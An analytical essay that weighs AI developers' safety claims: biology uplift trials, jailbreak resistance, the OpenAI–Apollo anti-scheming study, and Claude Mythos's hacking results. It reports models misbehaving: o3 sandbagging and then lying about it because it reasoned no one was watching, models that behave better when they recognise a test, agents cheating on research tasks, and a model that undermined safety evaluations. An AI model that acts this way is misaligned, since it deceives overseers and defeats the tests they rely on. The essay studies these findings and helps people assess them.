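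The participants' experience suggests why high test scores did not carry over to lab work. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Seven specialists who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI had anticipated some of this. They thought its errors could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and that beginners would still need practical skill and judgement.

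#### What the result leaves open

The trial is good evidence that a mid-2025 model could not turn an ordinary beginner into a competent virologist over a summer. It included Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had activated ASL-3, and GPT-5 for the last two weeks, but not Grok.

The trial is poor evidence that the models gave no help. With so few successes, it would have detected a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence only about 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time. The forecasters' ratio of 27 to 12, or 2.25, falls inside the interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so they may have been right about how much AI helps even though they clearly misjudged how many people would succeed.

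The trial also left out much of what an attacker would face, which made the work easier than a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and the researchers simplified some of the tasks. But a determined attacker might have more than eight weeks, more practice with AI or some scientific training. The specialists who tested ChatGPT agent expected the largest gains for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, whom the trial excluded. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

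The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design. It is also unclear which result the industry would have wanted, since a finding of no effect weakens its claims about what its models can do but supports the case for releasing them.

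The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, obtained more worrying results. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. The interval, from 2.8 to 7.9, excludes a small effect. Both studies can be right, because someone may write a good plan with a model's help and still fail to carry it out. AISI also reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model, and that those who used it more did better, but it has not yet published those studies in enough detail to compare them with the trial.

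Models have since improved, and laboratory trials are too slow to keep up, as Anthropic complained when it rewrote its scaling policy. The companies' newer documents do not provide comparable evidence. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) describes how the company trains the model to refuse requests that show a clear intent to break the law. xAI has also said that it tests biological ability before each release and that outside evaluators such as LatchBio add to its own checks. These statements describe process and safeguards but do not show how much a 2026 model would help a beginner in the laboratory.

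### How well the safeguards hold

OpenAI made the strongest assurance of the three. In the ChatGPT agent system card, it claimed that with its safeguards "users cannot cause severe harm" by the routes it had studied. It accepted that somebody might discover a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, but considered that risk "sufficiently minimized".

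According to the card, training alone led the model to respond safely to 88% of difficult prompts from biosafety experts. A first filter caught 96% of material about biology, and a second caught 84% of the dangerous material in a hard test set. As a rough estimate, if each layer failed independently, a little over 2% of the difficult prompts would produce a dangerous answer that reached the user. The real figure for a skilled attacker could be much higher, because the three numbers come from different tests and an attacker looks for requests that defeat every layer at once. OpenAI says that causing harm would take weeks or months of persistent questioning, which gives it time to notice and ban the user. When it ran two days of testers' traffic through its enforcement system, its staff banned every active tester.

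Outsiders tested the agent before launch. AISI found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions, and OpenAI says it patched all of them. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours on the agent and found three partial weaknesses, each of which got past some of the layers of safeguards. It was concerned that the system relied heavily on one kind of monitoring, but thought the agent seemed harder to misuse than comparable models it had tested. OpenAI deserves credit for giving testers access and fixing what they found. However, readers know of these findings mainly through OpenAI's own card, so they are not strictly an independent check.

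In its own report, AISI says it tested more than 30 advanced systems over two years and found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it examined. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. But an expert needed ten minutes to get past the biological safeguards of one leading system and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, for another released six months later. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

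Protection also varied widely between developers. Basic, widely available methods defeated some recent systems, while others resisted specialists for many hours. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, and it attributes the differences mainly to how much work each company does on its defences. AISI does not name the systems, so readers cannot use these results to judge a particular company's assurances. Biological misuse is among the best defended areas, so the same companies' safeguards against other harms are probably weaker.

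In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best defended systems. Anthropic had said from the start that people would find new jailbreaks, so this does not prove its assurance false. But it is evidence against reading "ASL-3" to mean that the model was safe from determined experts.

xAI's assurance looked the most impressive on paper. It reported that Grok 4 answered between 0% and 1% of requests it should have refused, even when testers tried to trick it. The same model card gives a figure of 14% for harmful tasks in which the model acts as an agent. On the page where it offers the model to customers, Microsoft's *Grok 4* listing warns that the company's own evaluations found the model less aligned than others it sells in the same way, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. Microsoft has a commercial reason to speak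 well of a product it sells, which makes the warning more credible. It was not specific to biology, though, and xAI's narrow filters for biological weapons may work better than the model's general refusals.

A company's filters also work only while it controls the model. Anyone who obtains the weights can switch the filters off, which is why ASL-3 includes measures against theft. Developers of open-weight models publish their weights, and AISI estimates that those models are four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. If that is right, a dangerous ability that a company guards well today may be available without safeguards within a year. AISI still considers the delay useful because it gives governments and others time to prepare.

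### Claims that a model is not dangerous enough

The developers applied their precautions only to their strongest models. For other models, and for the strongest ones until 2025, they relied on claims that the models were not capable enough to be dangerous. In the review of evaluation reports mentioned earlier, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic supported such claims. He objected that the companies reported strong performance by a model, declared it safe, and usually did not explain what result would have changed their minds.

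OpenAI's earlier model o3 is his clearest biological example. It matched or substantially beat human experts on three of four tests, and OpenAI said scores on the fourth were close to the maximum. OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices meaningfully, but it did not show why o3 had not yet reached that point. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet help consistently with the main bottlenecks in weapons development, but it published six multiple-choice results without a human score for comparison. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4, released with Opus 4, remained below its threshold of concern. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet was weaker than Opus, but that doesn't establish that Sonnet was below the threshold.

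Without a stated threshold, a safety claim loses most of its value as evidence. If a company would have called the model safe whatever the score, the claim gives readers no reason to change their estimate of how safe it is.

Weak elicitation is a separate problem, because it lowers the score itself. Stein-Perlman's best examples concern AI research tasks. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on one test, then recalculated it with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72. On part of another test, Anthropic scored its Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21, while the evaluation group METR had obtained 0.51 with the same model. Biological tests can go wrong in similar ways. While the biosecurity group SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the agent apparently changed and began answering after one short step instead of a long search. Its scores on some tests fell below o3's.

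Invented figures show how this affects c. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model could give a novice meaningful help. Suppose also that a harmless model always passes the company's test. If testers elicit the model's capabilities well, a dangerous model passes 10% of the time, so a pass lowers the reader's estimate to about 2%. If they make so little effort that a dangerous model passes half the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 11%. A reader who trusted the test and then learned how weak it was should raise c from 2% to 11%, even though the model hasn't changed.

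The companies have responded to some of this criticism. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound and says it tested versions of the agent trained not to refuse, with various prompts and tools. AISI accepts that its tests may also understate what models can do, and in 2026 it reported that letting agents use more computing power changes their measured ability. Incomplete elicitation may therefore be a sign of carelessness, but it is also a limit of the science. Still, a company that calls its result a lower bound concedes that the result alone cannot show a model is safe.

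OpenAI also had to explain why it treated ChatGPT agent, but not o3, as High. Stein-Perlman writes in *ChatGPT Agent* that the two perform similarly. SecureBio agreed for most tasks but found the agent better at those that require combining many sources. On ten very hard questions of this kind, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. OpenAI answers that several small improvements can together push a model past a threshold. That is reasonable, but it implies that o3 was close to that threshold while it was on sale with fewer protections.

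The laboratory trial is better evidence for the companies' safety assurances than what the companies offered. Participants could use o3, Gemini 2.5 and Sonnet 4, but the models' high scores on biological tests did not translate into many more completed tasks. The companies may therefore have been right to say that these models would not help novices much. However, they had no trial of this size when they said it, and being right about mid-2025 models would not make the same unexplained judgement reliable for a stronger model.

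### What an even discount does here

The evidence supports some discount on both the claimed danger and the claimed safeguards. Mid-2025 models probably helped beginners less than the warnings led people to fear, and the safeguards stopped skilled attackers less reliably than the firmest assurances implied. Whether readers should raise or lower their estimate of the risk depends on how they had understood those assurances.

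Suppose, with invented figures, that two readers both took the 2025 warnings to mean a 0.5 chance (c) that a model could meaningfully help a novice. The first believed that the safeguards were 99% effective and put the risk at 0.005. The second noticed that the companies expected new jailbreaks, put the chance that the safeguards fail (f) at 0.2, and got a risk of 0.1. If the outside evidence then leads them to agree on 0.2 for c and 0.3 for f, both will put the risk at 0.06, which is 12 times the first reader's original estimate and 60% of the second's.

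The value of f also depends on who is attacking. Beginners most need a model's help, but they are the least able to do the seven hours of skilled work needed to break its safeguards, unless someone publishes a method they can copy. People with more training are more likely to get past the safeguards and better able to use what they learn, and the trial did not measure how much AI helps them. The trial's low success rates are a weak reason to lower c for models released since then, because they don't reflect a further year of progress.

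## Reported progress in alignment: the OpenAI and Apollo study of scheming

An assurance about alignment is harder to check than one about safeguards against misuse, such as filters and account bans. It concerns what the model does on its own, and a model that behaves well only when it expects scrutiny will pass most tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and the outside assessor Apollo Research made one of the strongest claims of progress on this problem. They reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that extra training had cut covert behaviour in two OpenAI models about thirtyfold.

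### What counted as a covert action

Scheming in the full sense requires a model to pursue its own goals secretly and consistently. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, whose *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (2025) describes the work in detail, said in a talk that current models do not really do this. The researchers therefore measured a simpler stand-in, covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". Examples include lying about finished work, secretly breaking a rule, and deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging). OpenAI reports finding covert actions in its own o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

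In one scenario, the researchers showed o3 a record of its own sandbagging on an earlier test and asked it to grade itself. Before answering, o3 wrote in its reasoning that it had sandbagged and that it could lie because nobody was monitoring this reasoning. It then answered that it had not sandbagged.

The researchers counted an action as covert only if the model's reasoning unambiguously showed an intention to deceive. According to Hobbhahn, about six people spent several days reading the reasoning to exclude cases where the model was just confused. He estimates that a looser standard would roughly double the measured rates of covert action. Because the standard was so strict, it is hard to dismiss as hype the finding that models sometimes deceive, at least in these artificial scenarios.

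### How the training worked

Deliberative alignment is an OpenAI technique that teaches a model a set of written principles and trains it to reason about them before it acts. Here, the first principle banned covert actions and strategic deception. Others told the model to report violations, to assume that a doubtful action was a violation, and to refuse and alert someone if it could not comply. The training had three steps:

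1. The researchers ran the model on training scenarios with the principles in view. They kept only the runs in which it acted honestly and reasoned from the principles.
2. They trained the model to reproduce that reasoning and those actions without seeing the principles.
3. They used reinforcement learning on similar scenarios and rewarded the model for its actions alone. Rewarding the reasoning as well could have taught the model to write whatever pleased the grader.

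In the core scenarios, the model could complete its task only by secretly breaking a rule, and the right response was to refuse and say why. A model could have gotten a perfect score by refusing everything, so the researchers added nearly identical scenarios that had an honest solution.

Nobody told the models to resist the training or gave them a hidden goal to protect. Hobbhahn calls this the easy, non-adversarial case. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the method would work on a model already trying to deceive its trainers.

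### The results

The researchers tested the trained models on 26 evaluations containing more than 180 scenarios. Different researchers had built the evaluations using different methods, and the scenarios covered sabotage, sandbagging and other behaviour well beyond the narrow rule-breaking in the training set. A large improvement on these evaluations is better evidence of progress than one on scenarios the models were trained on.

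| Measure | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | About 33-fold |
| o4-mini, covert actions | 8.7% | 0.3% | 29-fold |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% | 2.2-fold |

The last row comes from an internal OpenAI test based on the kinds of conversation people have with ChatGPT, such as one in which the model falsely claims to have improved a user's code. OpenAI warns that this reduction is not directly comparable with the others because the test uses a different method, and says it does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller. But this test is the closest of the three to ordinary use. If o3's covert actions fell only 2.2-fold in real use, a rate of 13% would drop to about 6%, roughly 15 times the 0.4% in the headline result.

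In the remaining failures, a model sometimes ignored the principles and sometimes cited them but lied anyway. In rare cases, it invented a principle, reasoning that the first rule required it to lie.

### Models that recognise a test

The models might have learned not to deceive, or they might have learned to recognise tests of deception and behave well during them. The second possibility would produce the same scores but no protection in real use.

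The researchers counted how often a model wrote in its reasoning that someone was testing its honesty or alignment. They did not count remarks that the situation might be a simulation. Hobbhahn puts the rate at about 2% for o3 before the training and about 5% for both models afterwards. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, he adds that the rate rose even though the researchers had removed runs containing such statements from the early training data.

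The researchers also edited the models' reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed statements about being tested and rarer when they inserted such statements. Recognising a test therefore caused some of the good behaviour. OpenAI concludes that models might scheme more in realistic situations that do not look like tests.

However, the model's stated recognition that it was being tested can't explain most of the improvement. o3's rate of covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points after training, but the trained model mentioned a test in only about 5% of runs. Even if it would otherwise have acted covertly in all of those runs, they would account for only about 5 of the 12.6 points, assuming both averages cover the same scenarios. Hobbhahn also thinks it very likely that recognition explains only part of the fall. But neither he nor this calculation can rule out a larger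 effect from recognition that the model never wrote down.

Ordinary capability training had a much larger effect on how often the model recognized tests. Over a long reinforcement learning run with no safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Hobbhahn described this as a separate model that OpenAI did not intend to release. In a March 2026 follow-up, OpenAI explained that the run was part of o3's training, before its safety training, and that more recent runs had shown similar increases in reasoning about graders and oversight. So the training that makes a model more capable can also weaken the tests used to show that it is safe. Readers who believe a developer's capability claims therefore have an extra reason to doubt its alignment scores.

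If the 2% that Hobbhahn gives for the released o3 is comparable with the 20.6%, stated recognition fell sharply between the end of that run and release. OpenAI found a similar drop in a scenario that tempts the model to falsify records, where reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have become honest for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing down what it had worked out about the test. OpenAI says it is still trying to tell which. In one sandbagging scenario, both rates rose, and misaligned actions went from 1.7% to 10.8%, so thinking about oversight does not always make a model behave better.

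Evidence from other models is mixed too. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing recognition of tests made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that saying they recognised a test had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved.

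Newer models do not necessarily mention tests more often. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control robots, found stated recognition of a test in 13% to 16% of 2,326 hazardous episodes, depending on how the researchers labelled them. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had rates at or near zero. These low rates are reassuring only if a model's written reasoning reveals what influences it, which is in question for Astra, as a later section explains.

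### How OpenAI and the press summarised the study

OpenAI disclosed the study's weaknesses. Immediately after the headline figures, its summary says that rare but serious failures remained and that the models' ability to recognize tests may have affected the results. But it also calls the thirtyfold reduction "a significant win" and leaves the much smaller improvement in realistic chats, the most realistic test, until after the key findings, where some readers would miss it.

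In the summary, OpenAI also gave a broader assurance that it had "no evidence" that its released models could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming. That is weaker than evidence that they could not, particularly since OpenAI explains on the same page why tests may miss such behaviour.

News outlets ran opposite headlines about the study. eWeek's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research* emphasised the improvement, while Datamation's *AI Models Can Now Scheme against Creators, OpenAI Study Reveals* (2025) emphasised the danger. Datamation wrote that models can hide their "true objectives", which goes beyond the evidence. The Decoder more carefully explained that the researchers measured covert actions because o3 and o4-mini were not yet capable of full scheming. Çıtak (2025), in *OpenAI research finds AI models can scheme and deliberately deceive users*, led with deception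 but described current scheming as minor.

The study's headlines about danger and about progress rest on the same scenarios and the same reading of the models' reasoning. A sceptic who dismissed the first as marketing but accepted the second would be treating two halves of one study differently. Apollo's involvement makes the study more credible than a purely internal one, but not independent, because OpenAI did most of the training and controlled Apollo's access to the models' reasoning.

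### Safety scores that rise with capability

One reason to doubt reported gains in alignment is that models may recognize when they are being tested. Another is the overlap, mentioned earlier, that Ren and colleagues found between safety scores and general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed.

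| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get round refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating a user's opinion | −66.8% |
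| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, the two main American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are close to being tests of general ability. *Safetywashing* concludes that around half of the benchmarks it examined largely track capability. The negative figures mean that the more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. A developer could therefore report better scores on truthfulness and ethics for a model that had become more dangerous in other ways.

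An improvement can be worthwhile even when the correlation is high. If a stronger model makes fewer factual errors, people who rely on it are safer. The figures come from models available in 2024, such as Llama 3, and may differ for current models.

The anti-scheming study largely avoids this problem because it compares the same model before and after a small amount of training. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that comparing methods on a single model controls for capability, but they warn that researchers often stop doing this once a benchmark becomes popular. They recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability.

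### Anthropic's automated researchers

An Anthropic study from August 2026 also kept the model constant and offers some of the best evidence that alignment methods are improving. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and concealed uncertainty. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models. The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

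The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures. According to Anthropic, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The gains carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The ten failures included sycophancy and jailbreaks, neither of which improved with capability in Ren and colleagues' data, so a general rise in ability is unlikely to explain the gains.

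Test recognition is also less likely to explain the results from the smallest models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that open models with up to two billion parameters could barely distinguish tests from real use, and four of the ten experiments used models of about that size. But for the same reason, those four experiments are a poor guide to how the methods would work on a frontier model that recognises tests well.

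Anthropic's chart makes the comparison with human researchers look more impressive than it is. For deception, the chart compares the agents' best methods, which closed 85% of the gap, with human proposals, which closed 20% on average. In the text, Anthropic reports that Claude's best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' best result came from about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

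In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, closing 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic says this was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment training. But the trial targeted and measured only the ten failures, so it can't show that the method would replace everything the normal training does. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further reinforcement learning.

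They caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. None of the reported methods came from those attempts. The check worked because the agents often revealed the cheating in their reasoning, and Anthropic accepts that future models may not. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) identifies a danger that does not require cheating. Much alignment research depends on judgements that are hard to check, so automated researchers could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a model they had failed to align. The ten failures in Anthropic's study are easier to check because benchmarks for them already exist.

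### What behavioural tests cannot establish

Even a good benchmark measures only what a model does during the test. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that such tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that suppresses an objective whenever someone tests it produces the same test results as a model that never had one. They apply this argument to the work by Apollo and OpenAI. They accept that close access helped the researchers draw out more behaviour, but deny that drawing out any amount of behaviour could verify that hidden objectives are absent.

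They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for showing that a model has a particular ability, or for setting limits on bias. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing models to ordinary software. Even a simple program can follow too many paths for anyone to test them all, so any claim about its reliability is a prediction from a sample. They argue that companies' statements about responsible development fill the gap between what the tests can show and the guarantees the public wants.

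The argument rules out proof, but tests can still provide evidence, because a model with a hidden objective may not hide it perfectly. As with the biological tests described earlier, a pass is weaker evidence the more often unsafe models would also pass. The strength of that evidence therefore depends on how well models recognise tests, which developers can't yet measure reliably.

Examining a model's internal workings may help detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple detectors, trained on a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Outside evaluators rarely have the access to run such detectors. Seth and Sankarapu also accept that these methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question alone.

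Anthropic has since provided a practical example of the problem. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The company calls it an open research problem to build alignment tests that represent how a model will behave in use. (The next section examines its claim that Mythos was its best-aligned model.)

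### How much outsiders can verify

OpenAI and Anthropic themselves supplied the most important caveats about their alignment results. This candour is a reason to trust them more than a company that reports only successes, but it does not let anyone else repeat the tests.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research organisation Simula, examines how much outsiders can check. It compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but does not test the models. Outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results because they depended on internal software, private methods, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. Simula found similar practices across the industry.

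Anthropic disclosed more than the other two about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination (test material in a model's training data). But it had stopped publishing some details about contamination. It had also added a safeguard that reduces the model's performance on certain advanced tasks without explicit notice to users.

Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic reported setbacks quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The card includes AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test and evaluate its behaviour. Its resistance to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, had also worsened. Simula says OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 contains comparable setbacks. AISI's finding deserves more weight than the headline,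 because an outside body produced it and Anthropic had a commercial reason to leave it out.

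## Claude Mythos: hacking ability and claims of good alignment

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. It withheld the model from general release and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's best-aligned so far "by a significant margin" and rates the risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier models.

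In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages and published the whole model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Olson and other critics cite this as a false alarm. The precedent is a fair reason to start out doubtful about Mythos, but outsiders can check the claims about Mythos much more easily than those about GPT-2, because the people who maintain a program can usually tell whether a reported flaw is real, while the harm from mass-produced text is diffuse and hard to trace.

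Withholding a product also costs money, which makes it better evidence of sincerity than a warning alone. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei listed the delay of Mythos among the costly things Anthropic has done for safety, while accepting that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. The system card states that Anthropic's scaling policy did not require it to withhold the model, so the company could have released it under that policy.

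### Turning flaws into attacks

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then build an exploit, a working method of using that flaw. Anthropic claimed a leap in both skills. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found much stronger support for the claim about building exploits than for the claim about finding flaws.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some sceptics had said that the two models were equally good. Epoch says they may have thought so because several early comparisons used a weaker internal version of Mythos, and others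 used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

Epoch attributes much of the jump to four sets of tests. Anthropic built one of them and, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), supported the development of two more. Only one of the four has no link to the company, though these links don't make the tests unfair.

AISI made a simulation of a 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too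 few to show that the success rate doubled, but the newer version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

Both simulations are easier than a real attack on a well-run company, because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded in April that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say how it would do against better defences. Anthropic's system card similarly reports that, in a harder test by outside testers, an early version failed to find any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an environment sealed off from other systems). However, the model's results in AISI's simulations were still improving when it reached the limit on computing power, so they may understate what it could do with more.

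#### The Firefox test

Anthropic's own test on the Firefox browser produced its most striking figure, which is also the easiest to misread. The company gave models 50 groups of crashes from Firefox 147, all caused by flaws that Mozilla, which makes the browser, had since fixed. The models had five attempts at each group, for a total of 250, and had to build an exploit that could run code of their choosing. A controlled crash counted as a partial success. Anthropic then repeated the test without the crashes caused by the two most useful flaws. *Firefox 147*, an online transcription of the charts in the system card, gives these results:

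| Model | Full success, all flaws | Full success, two flaws removed | Any success, all flaws | Any success, two flaws removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 4.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | About 0% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 0% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 12.0% |

According to the card, almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, whichever crash the model started from. The 72% therefore shows how reliably Mythos picks out the two best candidates and completes an exploit, not what share of the flaws it meets it can exploit. When those two flaws were removed, it rarely completed an exploit, though it got partway as often as before.

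Someone who took the first figure as a measure of breadth should lower their estimate drastically. But an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, and Opus 4.6 almost never succeeded with the same two available. The test also left out the browser's sandbox and other layers of defence, so even a full success would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer. Anthropic published the weaker result directly after the stronger one, which allowed critics to find it.

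### Finding flaws

The evidence that Mythos is much better at finding flaws is less clear. According to Epoch, serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but the increase coincided with Project Glasswing, which provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model. These organisations were therefore searching much harder, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch concludes that Mythos's advantage on a fixed budget is uncertain.

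The Firefox results raise the same difficulty. Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. But Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits Mythos "and other AI models" for its run of fixes. Mozilla also recalls that only months earlier, open-source maintainers mostly knew AI-generated bug reports as "unwanted slop", so the reports had clearly improved.

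The strongest reason for scepticism comes from curl, a widely used library for transferring data. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos reported five problems, but only one was a genuine security flaw, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos found problems better than the earlier tools had. Epoch takes this as a sign that AI was very good at finding flaws before Mythos.

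Curl is an unusually hard test because there may be few flaws left to find. A hypothetical tool might raise ten false alarms in any program of a certain size. If it also found 90 real flaws in a neglected program, 90% of its reports would be right. If it found only two in a well-audited program, about 17% would be right, even though the tool was no worse. Mythos could therefore be right in one in five reports at curl and much more often elsewhere. The curl result does show that Mythos adds little where people have already searched thoroughly with other AI tools.

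Epoch also cites the startup AISLE, which says small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding one.

### The 90.6% accuracy figure

By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws, a share Anthropic calls the true-positive rate.

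That figure covers 28% of the flaws Mythos rated serious and none of the nearly 17,000 it rated lower. Anthropic does not say that it chose the 1,752 at random, so the rest may be less reliable. The rate also doesn't show how many flaws Mythos missed. It partly addresses Khlaaf's complaint in April that the company had published no false positive rate, but it still doesn't compare Mythos with existing tools.

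Mythos was less accurate about severity. The assessors confirmed only 1,094 of the 1,752, or 62.4%, as high or critical. Anthropic used that proportion to estimate its scans would eventually yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws. It also reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software, but it had not published most of the details because attackers could use them before the flaws were fixed. The claim of "thousands" is therefore plausible, but as of May outside assessors had confirmed little more than one thousand serious flaws in open-source code.

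*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, by Patrick Garrity, reports a September check of Anthropic's public ledger of reported flaws. Garrity did the check for VulnCheck, which sells data on software vulnerabilities and so has a commercial interest in questioning a rival source. Among findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Garrity does not say how many findings this covers, and maintainers might be inclined to play down flaws in their own work. But the independent firms' assessments point the same way, so readers should probably reduce any count of serious flaws based on Claude's own ratings by at least a third.

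Garrity also questions the true-positive rate, because the ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the withdrawn findings were about 9% of the ledger's 2,736 entries, close to the error rate Anthropic had already admitted, and most of the others were still waiting for a maintainer to act. Withdrawals could rise as maintainers work through the backlog, so the ledger is not yet enough to judge the true-positive rate.

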